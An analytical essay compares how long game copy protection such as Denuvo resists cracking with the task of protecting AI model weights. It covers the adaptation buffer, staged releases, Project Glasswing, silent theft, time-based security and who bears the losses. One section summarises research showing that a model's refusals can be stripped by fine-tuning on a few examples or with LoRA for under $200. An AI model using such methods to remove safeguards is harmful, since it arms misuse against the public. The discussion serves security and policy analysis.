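People who doubt that piracy hurts sales often cite *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Commission. The Commission paid 360,000 euros for it in January 2014, but few people knew it existed until September 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency*. The researchers asked nearly 30,000 internet users in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden how much music, film, books and games they had obtained in the past year, legally and illegally. For every 100 games pirated, the researchers estimated 24 extra legal transactions.

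The main difficulty in measuring piracy's effect on sales is that people who love games tend to both buy and pirate a lot of them. Even after adjustment for age, country and stated interest in games, each pirated game in the survey was associated with about a third of an extra game bought on disc. That association may only reflect enthusiasts' habits, rather than piracy increasing sales.

Van der Ende and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, something that makes people pirate more but has no other connection with how much they buy. They chose attitudes to minor misconduct, such as travelling without a ticket, crossing at a red light or taking a pen home from work. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people who tolerate such things pirate ten more games per hundred people than others do and buy two fewer. If both groups like games equally, ten pirated games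 have displaced two purchases, a displacement rate of 20 per cent.

For games, the method gave these results:

| Kind of legal use | Change per 100 pirated games | Margin of error (two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on disc | +8 | ±38 |
| Legal downloads | +34 | ±24 |
| Legal streaming and console play | +9 | ±44 |
| Free games | −42 | ±50 |
| Cloud games | +60 | ±21 |
| All legal use together | +24 | ±45 |

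The total of 24 could reflect anything from 21 lost transactions to 69 extra ones. It also includes free games, so it does not measure sales. The estimate for cloud games, which run on a remote server, is precise but hard to attribute to piracy, since only 15 per cent of those surveyed used such services. A more likely explanation is that the same people try every new way of playing.

The method is fragile. Van der Ende and colleagues point out that people who admit to crossing at red lights may also be more willing to admit to piracy, in which case the survey would be measuring honesty. They tested other instruments, such as how well people knew internet terms and how often they read news online. Across the four kinds of media, the estimated effects ranged from 300 per cent displacement to 300 per cent extra legal use, depending on the instrument and the type of transaction. They chose moral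 attitudes as the instrument partly because the results looked plausible, and they warned readers not to attach much significance to the estimates.

The games industry emphasized that warning. ISFE complained that the researchers had treated games like music or films and had not engaged properly with publishers. It cited a review by the economists Danaher, Smith and Telang in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduces sales. But *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, an earlier review co-written by Smith, focused on music and film because most of the research does, and left open whether the findings apply to games. ISFE also admitted that the industry publishes no estimates of its losses because, it said, piracy affects companies so differently.

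### Why the two studies can both be right

Volckmann studied what a crack does to one new game, while van der Ende and colleagues studied how a person's piracy over a year affects the other games that person plays. Someone who pirates a new $60 game and then buys two old ones for $5 each counts as a gain in the survey. But if they would otherwise have bought only the new game, the industry has lost $50 and the new game's publisher has lost $60. Piracy can also lead a player to a different company's games, which doesn't help the publisher that paid for the protection.

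The survey's margin of error is wide enough to include Volckmann's result. If pirates take two copies of a game for every copy that customers buy, each 100 pirated copies need to displace only 12 or 13 sales to reduce revenue by a fifth. The survey's results don't rule out 21 displaced sales per 100 pirated copies. The researchers acknowledge that their finding of "no loss" means they could not detect one.

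Van der Ende and colleagues did detect a loss when they asked the same people which of 100 recent hit films they had seen, and how. They could then compare each person's viewing across different years' films. If someone watched five films illegally and five legally from one year's list, and ten illegally and none legally from another's, the extra five illegal viewings probably replaced legal ones. The person's general love of films cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both years. By this method, every ten illegal first viewings displaced about four legal ones, with a small margin of error. Piracy had reduced the hit films' legal viewings by about 5 per cent. The researchers recommended the same approach for other media. Games might not give the same result, but a blockbuster game in its first month has more in common with a hit film than with everything a person plays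 in a year.

In the same survey, 55 per cent of people who had pirated a game said they would have paid at least the market price for the last one, and 28 per cent would not have paid even the lowest price offered. These answers are limited evidence against the claim that most pirates would never buy, because people find it easier to say that they would pay than to do it. The prices in the question were also far below those of big new releases, and the average pirate was willing to pay €8.40. The critics' case is stronger for heavy pirates. Among people with more than 20 illegal transactions a year, van der Ende and colleagues found no displacement in any of their models. A person who downloads a hundred games could not have afforded to buy them all. The estimated losses were generally larger for lighter pirates.

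Most illegal downloads may therefore cost the publisher nothing, while a minority each cost it a full-price sale. The critics are right about the majority, but the vendors' case only requires the minority to be large enough. Volckmann's estimate suggests that it is, at least in the first few weeks after release and for the kind of game whose publisher buys Denuvo.

### A new test in 2026

McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls that for years Denuvo was the only way to keep a big new game off piracy sites in its first minutes. The hypervisor bypasses have removed much of that advantage. They could also fill the biggest gap in Volckmann's data, which included very few games whose protection failed in the first week. Researchers who repeat his comparison with games from 2026 should have many more such cases.

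Studies of lost revenue would have to count bypasses separately from cracks, because fewer players may be willing to use a bypass. If a release-day bypass drew away only a quarter as many would-be buyers as a crack, the publisher would lose about 5 per cent of its revenue instead of 20, and could still justify the cost of Denuvo. If it drew away most of the buyers that a crack would, the publisher would be paying for a delay it no longer gets. Strong sales for a game with a release-day bypass would therefore not prove that piracy is harmless, because most pirates might just have been unwilling to turn off their computer's defences.

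## The case that delay is enough for model weights

A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's building could aim, as Denuvo's clients do, only to delay copying. There are three arguments that this would be enough: the developer may need exclusive use of the model only briefly, other developers will soon build equally capable models, and people can use the time to prepare for misuse. Researchers have mostly written about the spread of AI in general, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to theft from a customer's machine.

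### How long a developer needs exclusivity

Stolen weights cost the developer sales only if somebody uses them instead of paying for the developer's product, and customers soon move on to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic released a successor in June and another in November, which it said was better at finding security flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A thief who needed seven months to extract the April model would have been two releases behind.

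Suppose that the commercial value of a set of weights halves every three months. By the half-life formula used earlier for games, protection that holds for six months covers 75 per cent of that value, and protection that holds for a year covers 94 per cent. The three-month figure is a guess, but the half-life would have to be much longer before a year of protection looked financially inadequate to the developer.

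A leading developer can also stay ahead while others catch up with its old models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the technical progress that lets a small company reproduce last year's best model usually lets the largest companies build a better one. A thief gets the old model but not the means to make the next one, or the products around it, such as Google's office software, which has its chatbot built in. A bank or a hospital is also unlikely to risk running stolen weights.

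The argument is weaker if the thief is a rival developer. A rival could study the weights, or train its own next model on the stolen model's answers, and keep that benefit after the stolen model is out of date. The argument also covers only the weights' commercial value, and they may stay useful for misuse longer than they stay commercially valuable.

### Why other developers would catch up anyway

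Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing power for training:

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Here *h* is the number of computing operations that the money buys, and *a* is the performance that a developer can get from them. Both increase as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

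They cite estimates that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or 13 over two years. That roughly matches their example of GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At the estimated rates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years and $600,000 in four.

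Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread. Guarding one company's weights does not stop that spread. Once someone else publishes an equally capable model, anyone planning misuse can download it and has little reason to steal the guarded one. Protecting the weights forever therefore prevents no more misuse than protecting them until then. That could be less than a year if open-weight models stay as close behind as they have been.

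Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample, since governments have restricted them for decades. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. AI has a similar bottleneck only while a capability requires an enormous computing cluster. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy, and recommends building AI systems that detect and block attacks.

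Even when costs fall, somebody still has to train an equivalent model and make it available without effective safeguards. If everyone who could do so held back, the original weights would stay worth protecting for longer. Pilz and colleagues also note that the leading developers now keep their training methods secret, which slows others down. They count theft as a separate way for capabilities to spread, and want to lengthen the time before dangerous capabilities reach malicious people. Their argument implies that protection is useful for a limited time, but a theft during that time could still do harm.

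### Preparing during the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the fullest account of how to use the time gained by delay. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to people who want to prevent any spread of models that could help terrorists. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever models are most advanced at a given moment, and governments can track these because such models need so much computing power. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Even if that ability is expensive at first, it may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later, so restricting it would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

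Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Infrastructure operators can rework their security, software makers can build the newest AI into their defensive tools, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

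Her argument can be stated as a condition. Let *F* be the date when defenders learn what is coming and *A* the time they need to prepare. Let *T* be the date when someone steals the weights and *D* the date when an equivalent model becomes freely available. The defences are ready in time only if

*F* + *A* ≤ min(*T*, *D*)

For example, suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare after learning of a capability, and an equivalent open-weight model will appear after 18. Protecting the weights for 12 months is then enough, while a theft after four months would leave defenders exposed for eight. But if they need 24 months, no protection of the weights is enough, because the open-weight model will appear first. Rapid diffusion therefore shortens both the time protection needs to last and the time defenders have to prepare.

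Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay wide availability, and better forecasting can give defenders an earlier start. She sees value in developers keeping their newest models private for months or years. She is also open to securing model weights as part of a broader strategy, but not to making permanent secrecy the goal.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by when they take effect. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and letting very few of them open the files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack by planting misleading documents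 among the real ones.

These measures work whether the criminal stole his model, downloaded it or trained it himself, whereas protecting a model's weights helps only with that model. Bernardi and colleagues give leaks and theft as one reason why society can't rely only on controlling the models. They recommend that developers release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt, and developers have tried this at least twice for that reason.

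### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day, and published only the smallest of four versions. It released the others over the following nine months, ending with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of the delay as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

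OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and the average scores rose with size from 6.07 to 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but judged this rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

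In its final announcement, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that students had already done so. Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers a complete example of a staged release. That summer, OpenAI (2019) had concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

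Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". GPT-2 was probably too weak to show whether such a delay prevents harm, but the episode supports the diffusion argument, since others caught up within the nine months. It also shows that a developer can do useful research during a delay, although most of that research measured the danger rather than reducing it.

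### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's delay in 2026 involved a far more capable model and a more specific threat. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and withheld it from the public. The company reasoned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In June, it announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

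The partners found over ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

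Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the project began, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, so even the flaws reported on the first day had not reached that deadline. Anthropic said it ended the wait because its safeguards against misuse were now strong enough, and did not cite the state of the repairs as its reason.

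Those safeguards preserved some of the defenders' head start after June. Fable 5 runs under Anthropic's control, and when users ask about certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the system that redirects risky questions. The head start still depends on nobody stealing the weights or releasing an equally capable model without such controls.

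Repairs continued after the release but did not catch up with discoveries. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12 per cent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the number patched in early September at 421. At that pace, the other 4,458 would take about three and a half years. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicate earlier ones and Anthropic probably misses some patches, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

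Critics see little benefit so far. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's itemised public ledger in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he also reports that attackers had exploited just 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic. He takes this low number as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but it would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

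The uneven results suggest that *A*, the time defenders need, varies greatly. A company with its own engineers can repair hundreds of flaws in weeks, but overworked volunteers may benefit less from another month of secrecy than from money or staff.

### Knowing when the delay will end

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when their delay would end, and OpenAI reserved the right to change its schedule if a partner's findings or misuse of a smaller version gave it reason to. A developer whose weights are in customers' buildings can't count on choosing when the delay ends. Meta's Llama leaked one week after the company began giving it to researchers, as Bernardi and colleagues note. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*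 (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Those leaks were public, but if a thief keeps quiet, defenders will keep working to a schedule that no longer applies. For delay to be enough, defenders need a dependable estimate of the shortest time the protection will hold, and that time has to be longer than their preparations take. A publisher with many games can rely on an average, but a single early theft of model weights could end the buffer for everybody.

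A game publisher profits from a delay without further effort, but delaying the theft of weights does nothing against misuse unless hospitals, software maintainers and governments use the time to prepare. Most of them don't work for the developer or share in its revenue. Bernardi and colleagues warn that even well-informed societies can be slow to act. The harm from smoking was widely understood for decades before societies took measures to reduce it.

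Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people and does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control. Opponents add that nobody can recall a stolen model if the defences come too late. Toner responds to the risk of running out of time by calling for large defensive projects to start urgently, since she expects attempts to restrict access indefinitely to fail.

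## The case that delay is not enough for model weights

A game publisher can accept a crack after twelve weeks because few people are still buying the game at full price by then. A person who wants to make a biological weapon doesn't need the latest AI model, only one that is good enough. Critics of delay point to this difference and add that nobody can recall a stolen model, that the thief may keep the theft secret, and that most of the harm falls on people who had no say in how well the developer protected the model.

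### Abilities that do not go out of date

A model's commercial value depends on how it compares with other models, but its misuse value may depend on its absolute ability. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen can still do so when better models are on sale. If misuse value never falls, its half-life in the half-life formula is infinite, and a delay of any length protects none of it. However, if the danger stays constant over a limited period of ten years, one year of protection avoids a tenth of it.

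Two leading developers define some dangerous abilities in absolute terms, using a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the middle of three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model that crosses either threshold today will still be over it in ten years, however ordinary it has become.

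A stolen model that can do AI research may become more dangerous with time. The case for delay depends on the thief getting the old model but not the means to build the next one. Google DeepMind has warned that unrestricted access to a model that speeds up AI research could significantly help a thief progress to more powerful ones, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Google DeepMind recommended stronger security for these models than for those that could help with biological weapons.

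The best reply is that a theft may stop mattering once other developers catch up, even if the stolen model is still dangerous. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after 18 months, 12 months of protection cover two thirds of the time in which a theft would matter. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to product releases, arguing that another release probably adds little risk if comparable models with few safeguards are already public.

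But this reasoning lets each developer excuse its own weak security by pointing to the others. Anthropic's policy shows how hard this is to avoid. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since early 2026, the company has held that the combined risk from all developers is what matters, and that one careful company could make the world less safe by falling behind careless ones.

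Defences can also make a model's abilities less valuable, even though the model never loses them. When DeepMind set its security levels, it cited the difficulty of defending against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a reason to guard the weights, and the prospect of automated cyber-defence and social adaptation as a reason not to demand still higher security. The absolute-ability argument is therefore strongest for threats that defenders can do little about.

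### A copy that nobody can recall or repair

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a hosted model. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report of the same name. If the contractors had copied the weights instead, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

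A developer also can't repair a stolen copy, so the thief can keep exploiting any flaw in its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, so the thief doesn't get them. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and restricted access, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 too.

The refusals inside the model are easy to remove by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples. Developers use the same method to install the refusals, late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. A few examples of obedient answers to harmful requests can therefore undo them and leave the knowledge in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments:

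- Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, in its version with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. They used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers instead of changing all the weights.
- Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples.
- Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with a handful of harmful examples, and found that even harmless training data could have that effect.

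Developers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove. But in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that removing them still took only minutes and a few dozen examples, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the model keeps its full capabilities afterward, and that a thief could distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

Most of this research used open-weight models, but a stolen closed model could be worse. It is usually more capable, and the thief has no reputation or customers to lose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Its use is also hard to trace. Developers of closed models can watermark output as their servers produce it, but someone who runs the model himself can leave the watermarks out, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

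Fine-tuning attacks also work on some closed models. Zhan and colleagues removed one model's protections through its developer's customization service, but the developer could still close the account or withdraw the service.

Defenders of delay can answer that a copy is useless without the computers to run it. The most capable models need so much computing power and skill that, for now, mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that governments should oversee the computing infrastructure instead of trying to restrict the weights. If that worked, there would still be some control over a model after its weights were stolen. Oversight would work best against large-scale misuse, such as thousands of copies of a model attacking networks at once.

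Controls on computing power would work less well against someone who needs to run only a few copies of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concedes that removing the safeguards takes too little computing for any plausible reporting threshold to catch. A government that steals weights probably has its own data centres. A customer who extracts a model from the server in his basement already has a machine powerful enough to run it.

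### A thief who keeps quiet

Unlike a game cracker, a government that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. If it does, the developer will not look for the security flaw, and other governments will not know what the thief can do. A criminal group that plans to use the model has similar reasons.

The attackers most likely to get past strong protection are also the most likely to keep the theft secret. Anthropic designs its current security against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and treats governments with previously unknown hacking methods as out of scope. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems.

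The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft had happened. If thieves had taken weights three times, and each theft had a one in four chance of becoming public, the chance that all three would stay secret would be 0.75³, or 42 per cent. Sellers of game protection can use the dates of earlier cracks to estimate how long the next product may last, but developers of AI models may not have such a record.

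Victims of other thefts have taken a long time to notice. According to an article from RSA Conference, a computer security event, hackers spent more than a year inside the US Office of Personnel Management before anyone detected them. The retailer Target acted on a breach only after a bank employee tipped off a journalist. The article gives an average of 200 days from break-in to detection. These cases are about ten years old, and detection may have improved since. But if a model's theft went unnoticed for 200 days, more than half of a one-year adaptation buffer could be gone.

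One reply is that developers can make secret theft slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the output of a model's servers, so that stealing the weights undetected would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, partly for the same reason. Both measures monitor the network, so they do little against a customer who can connect a drive to the machine, and the developer can't see the results in an installation with no outside connection.

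A government that steals weights and keeps them secret also does less damage in one respect than a public leak, which makes them available to every amateur who wants to make a poison. The damage stays limited in this way as long as the government protects the weights better than the developer did.

### Safes, alarms and the time to respond

Locksmiths accepted long ago that no safe is impregnable, and safes are rated by how many minutes they resist attack. The American testing organisation UL (2009) has classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-60X6. TL stands for attack with tools and TRTL for attack with tools and cutting torches. The number is the time in minutes, and X6 means that the testers may attack the body of the safe as well as the door. For a TL-15 rating, two skilled testers have 15 minutes to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches, according to American Security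 Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. They study the engineering drawings beforehand, and the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the same company's *UL Rated Safes*.

Fifteen minutes are useful only if someone comes. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied this idea to computer networks. His rule is

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is the time that the protection holds, *D* the time it takes to detect the attack and *R* the time it takes to respond. In Schwartau's example of a jewellery shop, the alarm goes off within a second of the window breaking and the police arrive two minutes later. If the glass offers no resistance, the robbers have 121 seconds. The legal technology association ILTA (2025) describes a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who need another five to arrive. A TL-15 safe would hold long enough for that bank.

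Under this rule, delay is a reasonable goal only as part of a system that stops the attack. A game publisher can manage without responding to attacks, but a developer whose model weights are on a customer's premises needs an alarm and someone to respond to it.

Suppose a technician at a bank tries to extract a model from a server there. He needs almost 72 hours to get past the encryption and another 33 minutes to copy two terabytes of weights to a drive at one gigabyte per second, so *P* is about 72 hours. A connected server sends the developer a signed report every 24 hours, and a missing or faulty report raises the alarm. Inspectors check a disconnected server every 30 days. In both cases, an inspector needs 12 hours to reach the building and take the machine away. These figures are invented, and the table gives the worst case.

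| | Connected server | Disconnected server |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (*P*) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Detection (*D*) | 24 hours | 720 hours |
| Response (*R*) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| *D* + *R* | 36 hours | 732 hours |
| Outcome | Inspector arrives 36 hours before the copy is complete | Inspector arrives 660 hours after the copy is complete |

The same protection is enough in only one of the two buildings. The developer could make the disconnected server safe either by raising *P* tenfold or by leaving the hardware as it is and inspecting it daily. This is why Schwartau advised companies to speed up detection and response and rely less on protection, whose strength they can't measure.

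The example also assumes that the bank wants to catch the technician. If the bank itself is the thief, it owns the building, employs the guards and controls the alarm. It may refuse to let the inspector in, in which case *R* has no upper limit.

For networks in general, Schwartau measures risk by exposure time, the time an intruder has to do damage without interference. Even a late response then helps, because it cuts the damage short. With weights, nearly all the damage is done when the copy is complete, and a response an hour later can't undo it any more than one a month later. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers and issue new ones, and the police may recover a jeweller's stones. No response can restore the state before a theft of weights, because the thief still has his copy after the server is seized, and police who find a drive with the weights on it can't know whether it was the only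 one.

Detecting the loss of model weights can still reduce the harm, even when it is too late to save them. The developer can warn hospitals and software makers that the adaptation buffer has ended, and governments can tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures depend on the developer being willing to announce that it has lost the weights.

### Losses that fall on other people

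A game publisher that buys too little protection loses its own money and hurts hardly anyone else. By contrast, OpenAI's framework covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage or losses, and most of that harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

A developer that counts only its own losses may buy too little protection, because a theft can also harm others. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million in sales and has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an attack that does $50 billion of damage to others. The expected damage to others is then $1 billion. A $30 million security measure that cuts the chance of theft from 15 to 5 per cent would save the developer an expected $20 million, so the developer would reject it, even though it would save everyone else an expected $100 million. The customer that houses the server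 has even less reason to pay, since it would lose neither the sales nor the cost of training.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says the companies' incentives are misaligned in this way. It estimates that security against the most capable governments could take five years of research and massive investment, and says government involvement will probably be needed. Faisal reported that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to.

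Developers can reply that they already consider more than their own sales. A catastrophe involving a stolen model would damage their reputation, and the law now limits their choices. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with a California law on catastrophic risks and the European Union's code of practice, which covers the cybersecurity of the most powerful models. Stricter security can also harm other people by slowing useful research or keeping a hospital from running the model. These are good arguments against demanding unlimited protection, but they don't show that a level chosen for commercial reasons would be high enough.

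Developers' safety policies base the required security on what a model can do rather than how long it will sell. OpenAI's 2025 policy requires security controls once a model reaches a high level of ability in biology, hacking or improving AI itself, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic recommends that developers present a strong argument that theft of their weights will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For a model that helps people with basic scientific training make known weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams. For a model that could replace the experts needed for new weapons, it has to cover well-funded groups. For a model that automates AI research, it has to cover teams backed by the most powerful governments.

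Anthropic also promises to maintain or strengthen its protections against the first of these dangers, while publishers often remove Denuvo within a year. But Anthropic recommends the stricter standards to the whole industry and does not commit to meeting them alone. DeepMind likewise warns that its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. A single developer that aims only to delay theft could therefore undo much of what the others achieve by trying to prevent it.

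## How long protections have held, from floppy disks to 2026

The arguments for and against delay both depend on how long a protection lasts. For games, the record goes back to the 1980s.

Press figures for the same game often disagree, so it is safer to count the days between release and crack. The maker of StarForce, a Russian copy protection, boasted that *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* held for 422 days, and another common figure is 424. The game came out in North America on 29 March 2005 and in Europe three days later. The crack came out on 26 May 2006, 423 days after the North American release and 420 after the European one. Reports also disagree about *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, which was released on PC on 28 January 2016 and cracked on about 9 August, 194 days later.

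In the table, day 0 is the official release, and a minus sign means the bypass or crack came earlier. A dash means no separate bypass is known to have come before the crack.

| Game | Release | Protection | Days to first bypass | Days to full crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dungeon Master* | December 1987 | Specially made floppy disk | — | about a year |
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | 29 March 2005 | StarForce 3 | — | 423 |
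| *Assassin's Creed II* | March 2010 | Ubisoft's always-online system | undated | about 7 weeks |
| *Lords of the Fallen* | 28 October 2014 | Denuvo | — | more than 34 |
| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* | 18 November 2014 | Denuvo | — | about 35 (some computers), about 300 (all) |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | 28 January 2016 | Denuvo | about 190 | about 194 |
| *Resident Evil 7* | 24 January 2017 | Denuvo | — | 5 |
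| *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* | 17 October 2017 | Denuvo | — | 0 |
| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | 27 October 2017 | Denuvo, VMProtect and Ubisoft's own check | — | about 99 |
| *Hitman 2* | 13 November 2018 | Denuvo | — | −3 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 10 February 2023 | Denuvo | — | about 12 |
| *Assassin's Creed Mirage* | 5 October 2023 | Denuvo and VMProtect | undated | at most 1,075 |
| *Doom: The Dark Ages* | 15 May 2025 | Denuvo | undated | about 300 |
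| *Resident Evil Requiem* | 27 February 2026 | Denuvo | less than 1 | 40 or 41 |
| *Crimson Desert* | 19 March 2026 | Denuvo | 0 | at most 138 |
| *Pragmata* | April 2026 | Denuvo | −2 or −1 | about 30 |
| *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | 22 May 2026 | Denuvo | — | 0 |
| *007 First Light* | late May 2026 | Denuvo | undated | about 60 |

These are the best-known cases rather than a random sample, so their average would not represent protections in general. They do show that the time protections last has neither steadily increased nor steadily decreased over the years.

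### Before Denuvo

FTL Games released *Dungeon Master*, a role-playing game, for the Atari ST in December 1987. Its floppy disk had an area that read differently each time, which an ordinary disk drive could not reproduce. The game checked this area at many points, some long after the start, and stopped if it read the same every time, as it did on a copied disk. Accounts usually put the first complete crack at about a year after release, without an exact date.

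StarForce 3 installed its own driver on the player's computer and ran parts of the game's code inside a virtual machine. Two months before *Chaos Theory* was cracked, the cracking group Reloaded published a large collection of notes on how the protection worked, so crackers spent at least part of the 423 days studying StarForce rather than the game. Despite the long delay, Ubisoft, the publisher of *Chaos Theory*, switched to a rival, SecuROM, for *Heroes of Might and Magic V* in 2006, after players blamed StarForce's driver for crashes and organised boycotts. The team behind SecuROM later founded Denuvo.

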